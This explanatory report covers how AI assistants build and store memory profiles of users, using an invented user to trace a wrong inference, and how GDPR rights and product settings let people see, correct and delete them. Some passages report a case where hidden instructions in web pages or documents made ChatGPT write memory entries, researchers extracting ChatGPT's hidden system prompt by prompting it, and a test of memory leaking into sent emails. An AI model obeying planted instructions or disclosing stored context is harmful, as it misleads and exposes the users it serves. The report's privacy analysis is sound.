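# Seeing, correcting and deleting the profile an AI assistant keeps of its user

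## What an assistant's memory is and what contesting it involves

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs built on large language models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in April 2024, and most leading assistants now have one. They store information about each user and reuse it in later conversations. A user's profile is everything the assistant holds about them, both what they said and what the system concluded. Contesting a profile means finding out what it contains, deciding whether it is right, having the provider correct or delete what is wrong, and checking that the provider did so. EU data-protection law gives people rights to much of this, and the products offer settings for some of it. However, a single remark can leave traces in several places, and a setting or a legal request may reach only some of them.

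### Notes kept outside the model

Chatting with a trained model does not change its weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the software developer Willison (2024) described it as a common misconception that these tools learn from and memorise whatever people type into them. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface to its Claude models as "stateless", meaning that a program must send the whole conversation again with every new message to continue it. OpenAI uses the same word for requests to its own models.

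When a user types a second question, the application sends the model the first question, the first answer and the second question together, and the model generates the second answer. OpenAI and Anthropic can also keep the conversation on their servers, so the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The model still processes the earlier text each time, and OpenAI bills for it each time. When the user opens a new chat, the model receives nothing from the old one unless the application adds it.

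The application gives an assistant its memory. The provider stores memory entries such as "is vegetarian", and the application includes them in the model's input along with a request for dinner ideas. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, compare this to handing the model its notes again and again. This mostly helps anyone contesting a profile, because a provider can search, edit and delete notes in a database, whereas nobody can delete a sentence directly from a model's weights. However, if a provider later uses chats to train its models, traces of those chats can end up in the weights.

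Anthropic mentions that a programmer, instead of Claude, can write the earlier replies in a conversation. The model continues from whatever text it receives and has no recollection of its own to check a note against, so it uses a false entry in its next answer just as it would a true one.

ChatGPT's first memory system mostly saved an entry when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new system in June 2026, describes a background synthesis, a process that goes through many past chats and keeps an up-to-date picture of the user without being asked. The user gets to read a memory summary made from its results. Even under the older system, users wrote little of their own record. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from people who had obtained their data from OpenAI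 and donated them to research, and found that only 4% followed a detectable request to remember something.

### What the user said and what the system concluded

Take an invented user, Nora, who works in Dublin and has a personal account with one of these assistants. Over one spring she opens three chats about a difficult manager. She pastes in an email that criticises a late report and asks for help with a reply, adding that she can't afford to get this wrong again. Some weeks later she asks how to raise the manager's behaviour at their next meeting. Then she asks how much notice someone with four years' service has to give. By summer the assistant's memory contains these entries:

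- Has a difficult relationship with her manager
- Fears failure
- Is planning to resign

Nora did say that she and her manager get on badly, so that entry is stated data. She never said that she fears failure or that she means to leave, so those two entries are inferences. She asked about notice on a colleague's behalf and has no plan to leave. She is less sure what to say about the fear of failure, because she was certainly worried about that one email.

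Real profiles contain entries much like hers. Dash and colleagues reproduce one that describes a user who "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish the two sorts of statement by the step that produces them. The first step extracts facts the user gave. The second uses general knowledge about how people and workplaces behave to derive something the user did not give. Their software showed both steps to 18 ChatGPT users, using each person's own chat history. In their example, a woman asking for help with a sick-leave note mentions that she woke with a fever again and can still send a client handover that night. The software infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick.

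Commercial products often record guesses about the user as if they were facts. In data from Dash and colleagues, a user asked ChatGPT for bands like Nirvana, and it stored the entry "User likes Nirvana". The guess is reasonable, but the entry looks the same as one based on something the user had said.

Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each memory entry followed from the user's own words. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The model was not given the files that users had uploaded, so some of the unsupported entries probably came from a CV or a similar document. The figures also describe the older list of individual entries. A synthesis that condenses months of chats has more room to generalise, so I expect it to contain a higher share of inferences, though nobody has published the comparison.

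Inferences also differ in what would show them to be wrong. "Lives in Leeds" is a factual claim. An assistant might infer it from repeated questions about trains out of Leeds, and an address settles the matter. "Is stressed" describes a passing state, and when it is wrong, it is usually out of date. It may have been true on the day of the chat and false a few days later. "Fears failure" describes what someone is generally like, and no document can prove or refute it. "Will leave her job" is a prediction, which is neither true nor false until she leaves or stays. Nora's entry about planning to resign lies between a factual claim and a prediction. It describes a present intention, on which she is the best authority, but readers will take it as a forecast.

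The easiest way for a system to go wrong without inventing anything is to record a state as a trait, as when worry over one email becomes "fears failure". Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52% of the entries. Desires and intentions appeared in nearly 90% of those entries, while emotions and perceptions, which pass sooner, appeared in about 20% (an entry can count under more than one heading). They take this as consistent with OpenAI's policy of keeping durable details over short-lived ones. The policy makes sense for usefulness, but it also means the entries most likely to stay describe what a person wants and intends to do.

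### What a wrong entry can do

The most common effect is probably a slightly worse answer that nobody notices. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery that would suit a cake-loving friend. The system concludes that the user no longer has the allergy, and the mistake shapes every later recommendation. Nora might ask whether to apply for a promotion and get advice that favours the safe choice, or ask about a training course and be told it is hardly worth starting. Both answers would seem sensible, so she would have no reason to suspect that a stored entry had influenced them.

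Remembered details also turn up where nobody asked for them. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes asking ChatGPT to put a dog in a photograph into a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a sign for Half Moon Bay, the town where he lives, which he had mentioned in other chats. The sign was harmless, but the stakes are higher in the interview study *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), which describes how memory turns a remark about a disability, made for one task, into a lasting record that can resurface in settings the person never had in mind.

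Some of those settings include other people, because assistants increasingly send emails and use other programs for their users. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether Gemini would pass stored details to an outside recipient while sending email, and measured a leakage rate of 31.9%. The paper used invented personas and calls the test a proof of concept, so the result shows that such leaks are possible but is little evidence of how often they happen to real users. Still, an email to Nora's HR department that hints at her coming departure could harm her in a way that a later apology would not undo.

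A wrong entry may also lead to others. Dash and colleagues found that the overlap between new entries and the user's text rose from 70% to 84% when they included the user's earlier conversations and memories. They suggest that existing memories may influence later ones. If so, "is planning to resign" could lead to "is looking for work", and correcting the older entry would not correct the newer one.

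### The law in outline

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Most of its duties fall on the controller, which it defines as the body that determines "the purposes and means" of using the data. For a personal account like Nora's, that is normally the company behind the assistant. Where an employer buys the assistant for its staff, the employer may be the controller and the provider only its processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. A request should then go to the employer.

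Three rights matter most here. The right of access (Article 15) entitles people to a copy of their data and to information about its use. The right to rectification (Article 16) entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. The right to erasure (Article 17) entitles them to have data deleted on certain grounds, with exceptions. The controller has one month to report what it has done about a request, and can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. If it refuses, it must give its reasons within the first month and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. Even without a request, Article 5 obliges controllers to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. There is separate case law on whether "fears failure" is personal data in the legal sense and on what accuracy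 could mean for it.

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on a package of amendments that may change the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The present text of the GDPR applies until those negotiations end.

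### Four things a user must be able to do

A profile is contestable if the person it describes can see it, judge it, change it, and confirm that the change took effect. The GDPR supports each of these abilities to some degree, but they are worth considering separately because a product can offer one without the next.

Seeing the profile means having access to everything the system holds about the person, including inferences. A memory page in the settings may not show all of it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the memory summary as a high-level view that may omit details. Jarin and colleagues estimated that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika could see, on average, about 20% less than the assistants had stored. The researchers worked from outside the companies, through conversations with the assistants, so they could not measure the stored data directly.

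Users need more than the text of an entry to judge it. Nora can recognise at once that she isn't planning to resign, but to show why the entry is wrong she needs to know that it came from the question about notice. Software built by Monteiro and colleagues already links every inference to the messages behind it. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national regulators sit, describes the aim of access as letting people verify that their data is accurate and used lawfully, which then makes it easier to pursue correction and erasure (EDPB, 2025).

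People want different things when they change a profile. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted wrong or misleading inferences corrected or removed. Others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) argues, from earlier research, that people who discover how a system represents them want to reshape the whole representation, which correcting single items does not allow. Nora wants the resignation entry gone. She might replace the entry on failure with a note that she was anxious about one email, or she might decide that an assistant should not keep either version. A provider might also respond with suppression, which stops the assistant from mentioning something it still holds. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option does this, and OpenAI states that it leaves the original source in place.

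People contesting a memory most easily forget to confirm that the change worked. All five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested still revealed some personal details after deletion, although deleting everything reduced the leakage substantially. A deleted inference can also return because the system derives it again from a remaining chat, which this report calls recurrence. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that a user who turns memory off and later on again may find new remembered information drawn from old chats. If Nora deletes "is planning to resign" but keeps the chat about notice periods, checking the memory page once cannot show her whether the entry is gone for good.

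### Who else does this work

Few users will go through all of this alone. An adviser, who might be a union representative, a lawyer or a friend, can turn a complaint that the assistant has got someone wrong into a request that names the entry, the evidence against it and the remedy. To do this, the adviser may have to read many of the user's private conversations. The provider's privacy staff must establish who is asking, find the data wherever the company keeps it, and decide within the legal deadline. They must also work out what to do about an entry such as "fears failure", which neither they nor Nora can prove or disprove.

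If they refuse or don't answer, Nora can complain to a supervisory authority, the independent public regulator that each member state must have. Under Article 5 the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the authority can ask for evidence of a deletion, while Nora can only question the assistant and check its answers.

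## Where the profile is kept: entries, summaries, search indexes and model weights

A remark to an assistant can end up in four kinds of storage. The application may save it as an entry in a list, a background process may work it into a longer summary of the user, and a search index may hold it so the assistant can find it later. If the provider trains on the chat, traces of the remark can also reach the weights of a model that other people use.

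### How a chat becomes an entry

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory with a small share of users in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes how users could ask ChatGPT to create an entry, or ChatGPT could pick up details by itself. In one example, someone mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and when they later ask for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

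The model normally saves an entry by issuing a command. Along with the conversation, the application sends the model a description of a tool for storing notes. As it writes its answer, the model can include an instruction to that tool containing a sentence such as "Is planning to resign". The application stores the sentence in a database with the date and shows the user the rest of the answer. When the next chat starts, the application copies the stored sentences into the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's first message.

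The entry leaves out most of the chat. Nora asked a question about notice periods, but the entry doesn't show that it was a question. OpenAI said in 2024 that ChatGPT's memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", so a user who found a wrong entry in the list could not trace it to the chat it came from.

Some entries don't come from anything the user said. In November 2025, the security firm Tenable described how hidden instructions in a document or web page could make ChatGPT write to its memory, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026). If Nora finds an entry that fits none of her chats, it could have come from a page she once asked the assistant to summarise.

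The companies don't publish the instructions that govern what their assistants save, so complete designs are available only from research systems. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes one in which a small language model reads each turn of the conversation and extracts facts. The model labels each fact with a category, the time of recording, the date of any event, a confidence level and a status (active, superseded, expired or retracted). It also records which attribute of the user the fact concerns, so that "moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul". "Thinking about moving to London" leaves the old entry in place.

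Facts in this system also fade, and each category has a half-life, the time after which a fact counts half as much in the ranking, other things being equal. The half-life is 19 days for facts about identity and 4 days for practical arrangements such as a flight. After 38 days, an identity fact keeps a quarter of its weight and a flight time about a seven-hundredth. Emotional states have no category because Mullick and Tüzün think mood colours other facts. Nora's worry about one email would therefore have to go under another category, perhaps identity or health, and would fade only at that category's rate.

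### From a list to a background synthesis

A profile kept as a list of separate sentences goes out of date easily. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of two saved memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Both may have been true when the user said them, but the list doesn't show that the second affects the first.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that synthesized information from past chats as well as the list. OpenAI now says this first version was a supplement and never sufficient on its own. On 4 June 2026 it began releasing a rebuilt version to paying users in the United States, with other countries and free users to follow. The new version needs about a fifth of the computing power to serve free users, which made the wider release practical. It replaces the list, although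 users who have the option can switch back.

OpenAI has described the inputs and results of this process but not the procedure. In a typical design, a program periodically gives a language model the user's chats and the existing description, with instructions to write an updated description that replaces the old one. In OpenAI's example, a memory that reads "You're going to Singapore in July" changes after the trip to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the result is continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

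Inferences are harder to track in a summary because a line may rest on several chats and can change without any action by the user. Nora may object to "is planning to resign" on Monday and find on Friday that the summary mentions "a possible career change". She could reasonably wonder whether the provider corrected the entry or the system merely reworded it.

OpenAI tested the 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on recall, following preferences and staying current. The recall prompts called for a fact from earlier chats, such as which camera the user owns, and OpenAI scored whether the answer used it correctly. The preference test checked, for example, whether a vegetarian who asked for meal ideas got vegetarian ones. The prompts for staying current had a right answer that depended on how much time had passed.

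The Decoder reports that recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026, with the 2025 figure taken from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so about a quarter of those prompts still got a wrong answer.

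These are large gains in usefulness, but they provide little evidence that the profile is accurate. Each test starts from correct information about the user and scores whether the answer takes it into account. A system that also stored a dozen false guesses would score the same unless one of them made a test answer worse.

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction that same summer, from a summary to separate entries. Claude's older memory rebuilt a single summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 10 July 2026 announce that individual, categorised entries, which Claude reads and updates during conversations, are replacing it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August, gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. Claude has the new date in the next conversation without being asked to remember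 it. Some organisations on Enterprise plans still have the daily summary.

When a user deleted a chat under the daily summary, the next update dropped whatever came from that chat. In the new version, the entries stay until the user deletes them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If Nora deleted her chat about notice, the old Claude would within a day have stopped treating her as someone about to resign, and the new one would continue. But a system that writes entries during a chat has less need to reread old chats, so an entry that she deletes directly should be less likely to come back.

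### How the assistant finds old chats again

A provider can also leave old chats as they are and search them when needed to answer a question. Anthropic documents this for Claude's paid plans and calls the technique retrieval-augmented generation, which means finding relevant text and then giving it to the model along with the question.

To build a search index, the program usually cuts each chat into passages. A separate model, trained to give texts on similar subjects similar numbers, converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. The index stores each embedding with a pointer to its passage. When the user asks a question, the program converts it in the same way, finds the closest embeddings and copies their passages into the assistant's input.

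The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a question q and a passage p it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

where q · p is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |q| is the length of q. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Suppose Nora asks, "Should I apply for the team leader job?" To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the embedding of her question is (2, 1, 0), where the three numbers stand roughly for work, worry and food. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning anyone could name.

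| Passage from an old chat | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| How much notice does someone with four years' service have to give? | (3, 1, 0) | 0.99 |
| The email about the late report | (1, 2, 0) | 0.80 |
| A request for vegetarian dinner ideas | (0, 1, 3) | 0.14 |

For the first passage, the sum of products is 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 7. The product of the lengths, √5 and √10, is about 7.07, and 7 divided by 7.07 is 0.99. A system that retrieves two passages would therefore give the model the question about notice and the email.

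The passage that originally misled the system ranks first in the search results. Cosine similarity measures how related the two texts are, but it doesn't capture that Nora was asking on a colleague's behalf. Even if she has already deleted the entry "is planning to resign", the model now has her old question in its input and may draw the same conclusion again.

Many systems add a keyword search, because embeddings can miss names and exact terms. The system by Mullick and Tüzün takes the 60 facts closest by cosine similarity, 20 from a keyword search and up to 20 from the question's likely category. A small language model then picks 20 of them.

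They also measured how outdated facts affect the answers. On their test of 516 questions, the pass rate was 75.8% when none of the retrieved facts were outdated and 6.0% when any were. Outdated facts appeared in 27% of retrievals by Mem0, an existing memory system, and 8% of retrievals by one version of their own. Multiplying that 19-point difference by the 69.8-point drop in the pass rate predicts a 13.3-point gap between the two systems' pass rates. The measured gap was 12 points, which is good evidence that outdated facts explain most of it. False inferences reach the model the same way, but the test didn't cover them and they may do less damage.

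### What outsiders learned by probing ChatGPT

OpenAI did not publish how the 2025 version of memory reached the model, so outsiders tried to find out by prompting the model. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT for an outline of its system prompt, then for each section in full, and checked the results on a second account. He published them in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*.

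Rehberger found a dated list of the saved memories, which a tool named "bio" had written, followed by sections that he could neither see nor edit in the settings. For his main account, these sections included 15 notes on how he liked answers, 8 on past topics and 14 "insights" about him, such as his profession and city. Another section held about 40 recent chats, each with its time, a short title and every message he had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies. The last section contained 17 items of usage data, including the age of his account and the average length of his messages.

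The notes on preferences, topics and insights carried a confidence label, which read "high" in every case he saw. If the label never varies, it can't help the model tell a guess from a fact.

Willison ran a similar test on his own account, using a prompt that listed the section headings, and got back a long and recognisable profile. It included the claim that he "frequently cross-validates information", a conclusion about his habits drawn from many separate requests. His usage data labelled 30 of his last 121 messages as good interactions and 9 as bad. It also listed him as active on two days in the last one day, which is impossible.

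The method's weakness is that a model can make things up when it prints its input. Rehberger saw entries from one section appear under another. One outline mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened, which he thinks ChatGPT inferred from his chats about memory. Two people found matching sections with contents that fitted them, so the probing is good evidence for the general structure, but it is weak evidence for any single sentence. Nora should treat a line she gets this way as a lead to follow up.

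Some of the evidence is also out of date. Rehberger asked ChatGPT three times about one-off conversations from roughly a year earlier. It found none of them, so he concluded that it couldn't search old chats. OpenAI now says that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when this is likely to improve a response, and lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among its possible sources. That suggests some form of search, although OpenAI hasn't described how it works. Tech Times reports that the 2026 system stores the synthesised description apart from the chats and inserts it into the system prompt, but for this it relies on Tenable's work, which examined the system before the rebuild.

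### How chats reach the model's weights

Entries, descriptions and search indexes each belong to one account, so a provider can look them up. During training, a program feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text from many people. Each chat has a small effect on the same weights that every other text affects, so afterwards no part of the model corresponds to Nora.

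For personal accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default it does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education versions. Remembered information includes the system's inferences, so training may use "fears failure" as well as the email that Nora pasted in. Tech Times points out that this setting is separate from the memory setting, so a user who turns memory off has not opted out of training.

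A chat affects the model's weights only if the provider selects it for a training run. Deleting the chat before then should keep it out, but deleting it afterwards leaves the model unchanged, and methods for removing its influence without retraining are still imperfect.

A provider could instead train weights for one person, for example by fine-tuning a small set of extra weights on that person's chats and loading it whenever they log in. As of late 2026, no large consumer assistant is known to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe memory as information that a shared model receives alongside the conversation, which lets one copy of the model serve many users. Personal weights would be harder to inspect than a list of notes, because they contain no readable text. They might be easier to erase than shared weights, because the provider could delete the whole set without affecting anyone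 else.

### How one inference gets copied

Nora's question about notice might take this path through an assistant that keeps entries and also runs a background synthesis:

1. In the original chat she asks how much notice someone with four years' service has to give.
2. The application saves the entry "Is planning to resign".
3. The next synthesis produces a summary with the line "Nora is preparing to leave her job after difficulties with her manager".
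4. In a new chat she asks about a year-long training course at work, and the assistant replies that it is hardly worth starting if she is leaving.
5. She answers, "OK, I'll skip the course then", and the application saves that chat as well.
6. A later synthesis reads it and adds "Is avoiding long-term commitments at her current employer".

The search index may also hold embeddings of both chats, and if the training setting is on, either chat could be used to train a model.

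Whether the mistake can reinforce itself depends on what the synthesis reads. In 2025 Rehberger found only the user's messages in the section on recent chats. If the synthesis also reads only the user's messages, the assistant's remark about leaving could not feed back into the profile, but Nora's reply could, and she had no reason to resist advice that sounded sensible. The system would then have her own words as evidence for a decision that its mistake had produced. The feedback is more direct in Claude's newer design, because the model reads existing entries while it updates them.

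The entry, the summary and the second chat now all contain the claim that Nora is leaving. Someone judging her complaint could easily count them as three pieces of evidence, but all three come from one misread question. Deleting the entry at step 2 would leave the rest of the chain in place.

| Layer | Form | Can a person read it? | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat, file or email | Text or document | Yes | Deleting it where it is stored; disconnecting an app only stops future access |
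| Memory entry | A sentence or short topic | Yes, where the product lists entries | Deleting the entry itself; in ChatGPT's saved memories and Claude's current memory, deleting the chat is not enough |
| Synthesised description | Text that the system rewrites | Partly, through the memory summary | Deleting the remembered information and every source from which the system could derive it again |
| Search index | Embeddings that point to passages of text | The passages, but not the numbers | Deletion by the provider of both the passages and their embeddings |
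| Later chats that repeat the inference | Text | Yes | Deleting each of those chats |
| Weights of a shared model | Numbers common to all users | No | Retraining without the data; unlearning may reduce its influence |

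## What the main assistants store, show and let users change

Users can change only the parts of a profile that the product gives them access to, which vary by provider. OpenAI shows an overview of what ChatGPT remembers, Anthropic lists Claude's entries by topic, and Google gives Gemini users an editable summary but also tells them to delete old chats. Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI (the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and Messenger) and xAI's Grok mostly let people delete individual remembered details.

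Providers change these features often. OpenAI's help page on memory and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* both date from October 2026, and Anthropic's page dates from late August. Microsoft's page covers the Copilot app it released on 18 August. Meta's page on deleting remembered details dates from mid-2025 and xAI's (2025) consumer FAQ from May of that year, so either product may have changed since.

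### Defaults and off switches

Claude's memory is on by default for free and paid personal accounts. Anthropic says it is off in Team and Enterprise organisations until an owner turns it on. Gemini's memory is also on by default in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Google names consent as its legal ground for Memory in the EU and UK, which is awkward for a setting that is on by default.

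OpenAI does not say whether memory is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, only that features and controls vary by plan and region. In ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces set up for regulated work, the newer synthesised memory is off until an administrator makes it available.

Some memory features launched only in certain countries. xAI left out the EU and the UK when it introduced Grok's memory in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) announced recommendations based on memory and Facebook activity for the United States and Canada only.

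When a user turns memory off, the assistant often stops using their profile but doesn't delete it. If a ChatGPT user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but saved memories stay. Claude users can either pause memory, which keeps everything, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything. In the new Copilot app, turning off saved memories leaves the existing ones in place, according to Microsoft. In the older app, doing so made Copilot forget them, so someone who turns them off in the new app after switching could easily think they had cleared their profile.

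ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each offer a type of chat that is not saved to the user's history. A temporary chat in ChatGPT never creates memories, though it can use existing ones, and it becomes an ordinary chat if the user saves it. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, and xAI deletes Grok's private chats within 30 days. Nora could have asked about her colleague's notice period in one of these chats, but she had no way of knowing that the question would be misread.

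### What the user gets to see

OpenAI says a detail may be missing from ChatGPT's memory summary because it is less relevant, is unsuitable for the summary, or comes from a source that the product does not display individually. OpenAI does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable, and an awkward guess about someone's character might well be one such detail. The user can ask ChatGPT for more on a subject, and a "Sources" list under some answers shows which chat, saved memory, file or email contributed, though that list can also be incomplete.

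Anthropic makes the stronger promise that everything Claude remembers appears under "Topics" in the settings, as short texts the user can open. Jarin and colleagues estimated how much users can see as an average across five products, so their estimate doesn't show whether Claude's list is complete.

Chat search works separately from the list of topics, so even a complete list would not cover everything Claude can use. Each project, a workspace for related chats, has its own memory. Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating longer tasks, shares the main memory, so an entry might come from a task rather than a conversation.

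Google lets eligible users read Gemini's memory summary in the settings or by asking "What do you know about me?" Its privacy notice lists "chat summaries and personalised insights" among the data Google collects, but doesn't guarantee that the memory summary includes all of them.

Copilot and Meta AI list saved details, but both also use data from their companies' other products. Microsoft can use activity in its search engine Bing, its browser Edge and its news site MSN to personalise Copilot. In Meta's example, a user asks for a family outing, and Meta AI suggests concert tickets and brunch based on the home location on the user's Facebook profile, recent views of country music videos and a memory that the user has a partner and two children. The memory list would presumably show only the family, so a user who checked it would not learn that the videos had influenced the suggestion.

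### Correcting an entry and deleting its source

ChatGPT users can type a correction into the memory summary or highlight a passage and correct it. Claude users can rewrite a topic, and the new text applies to every later conversation. Gemini users can add, fix or delete details in the summary. Microsoft's page for the new Copilot app and the page on Meta AI describe deleting memories but not editing them.

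Nora could therefore replace "Fears failure" in Claude with "Was anxious about one email in spring". In Copilot she would delete the entry and then, if she wanted, tell the assistant the new version.

If she instead deletes only the chat about notice periods, a memory entry made from it can remain in both ChatGPT and the current Claude. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises deleting both the memory and the chat to remove something fully.

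Google, by contrast, tells users to delete a chat if they want Gemini to stop using it to personalise answers. If Nora only edited the summary, the chat would remain in her activity, and Google does not say whether Gemini could draw the same conclusion from it again. In any of these products, it is safest to delete both the entry and the chat.

Other assistants have similar gaps. Meta warns that Meta AI may still mention a deleted detail if the user has talked about it recently. Telling Grok to forget a chat leaves that chat in the user's history, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025). Copilot's older app stopped using a conversation for personalisation once the user deleted it, but Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, keeps memories saved from a chat after the user deletes that chat.

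Connected apps add another step to deleting information. In March 2026, when only paying users in the United States could use Gemini's deeper link to Gmail, Photos and other Google services, Google told them to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini could still find the information in whichever one remained. Deleting an email in Gmail may take days to affect Gemini.

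Providers may also keep copies for some time after a deletion. OpenAI may hold logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. xAI takes up to 30 days to remove deleted conversations, but it can keep them longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has separated them from the account. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit. But if human reviewers have looked at a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

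Google says these reviewed chats are no longer linked to the user's account. That gives Nora some protection, but the email she pasted in could still identify her if it names her and her manager. Without that link, she also probably couldn't find or delete the reviewed copy herself.

### Sensitive topics

Claude is the only one of the six assistants whose provider describes a general exclusion of sensitive topics from memory. By default, it does not store information about subjects such as health, race, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity. Users can opt in, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves such information. Turning the setting off again removes the sensitive entries. Some things stay out of memory even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

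Anthropic also warns that ending a pause turns on both ordinary memory and sensitive-topics memory. This probably applies to people who had opted in before the pause, but the setting is worth checking after resuming memory.

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that users share, and Google states that Gemini may use sensitive details from chats to personalise answers. Both companies suggest using a temporary chat for such subjects. Microsoft advises people not to give Copilot data that might reveal details such as their health or religion, unless they are happy for Microsoft to use it.

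This leaves users largely responsible for recognising a sensitive subject beforehand. That works reasonably well for a diagnosis, but less well for an inference, which the user may not expect. Even Claude's exclusion might not cover "fears failure", a trait that could come up in therapy but also looks like an ordinary remark about someone's working life. Anthropic's examples don't make clear which it is.

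### Training, advertising and safety checks

Like OpenAI, Google may train its models on a user's data unless the user turns this off. It uses saved Gemini activity, including memories and chats imported from other assistants, while the "Keep activity" setting is on. The older Copilot app and Grok let users turn off training, but only for future conversations. Meta uses conversations with its assistant to improve its AI, and its memory page gives no way to refuse. Anthropic's memory page does not mention training or advertising.

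OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that past chats and memory can help choose the ads if the user has personalised ads turned on, and that a separate switch controls whether memory is used for ads. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. According to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, OpenAI said it would ask people to opt in before personalised ads began.

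OpenAI's ad system keeps its own list of inferred topics for each user, in addition to the assistant's memory. Users can read and delete this list in the ad settings, and deleting it does not affect their chats. If Nora had a free American account with personalised ads on, the assistant's mistake about resigning could plausibly lead to her seeing ads for recruitment sites. The advertisers would not learn why she saw them, because OpenAI gives them only totals such as views and clicks.

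Microsoft may use Copilot's saved memories and chat history for personalised ads, but users can turn this off. People with a Microsoft 365 subscription may see no ads in Copilot. A separate setting controls whether Copilot chats affect what Bing, Edge and MSN show.

Meta gives users the least choice over how their conversations are used. It planned to use conversations with Meta AI to select content and ads from 16 December 2025, and MacRumors (2025) reported that users could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta says it does not use subjects such as health, political views and sexual orientation to target ads. According to its help page, whether it uses conversations for ads depends on the region. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. xAI says it does not share user data with others for advertising.

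ChatGPT may also add a remembered location or diet to its web searches. Some safety uses continue when memory is off. OpenAI may still use limited context in rare, high-risk situations, and Google uses chats, with human reviewers, to protect people and its services whatever the "Keep activity" setting. The reason for these uses is obvious, but neither provider describes a way for users to see or correct the context that a safety check relied on.

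### Work accounts and data exports

Anthropic includes all memory data in Claude's data export, so users can compare the file with the list on the screen. OpenAI's memory page does not mention data export. Google, Meta and xAI each let users download data, but users may want to check whether the file contains the remembered information or only the chats.

Anthropic states that owners of a Team or Enterprise account cannot view or edit an individual's memories, but that administrators can export all memory. Employees therefore have reason to assume that their employer can obtain the entries. Incognito chats don't feed Claude's memory, but they do appear in the organisation's exports. An owner who turns memory off for the organisation deletes everyone's entries. Claude's audit log records that decision, but not the corrections that individual members make.

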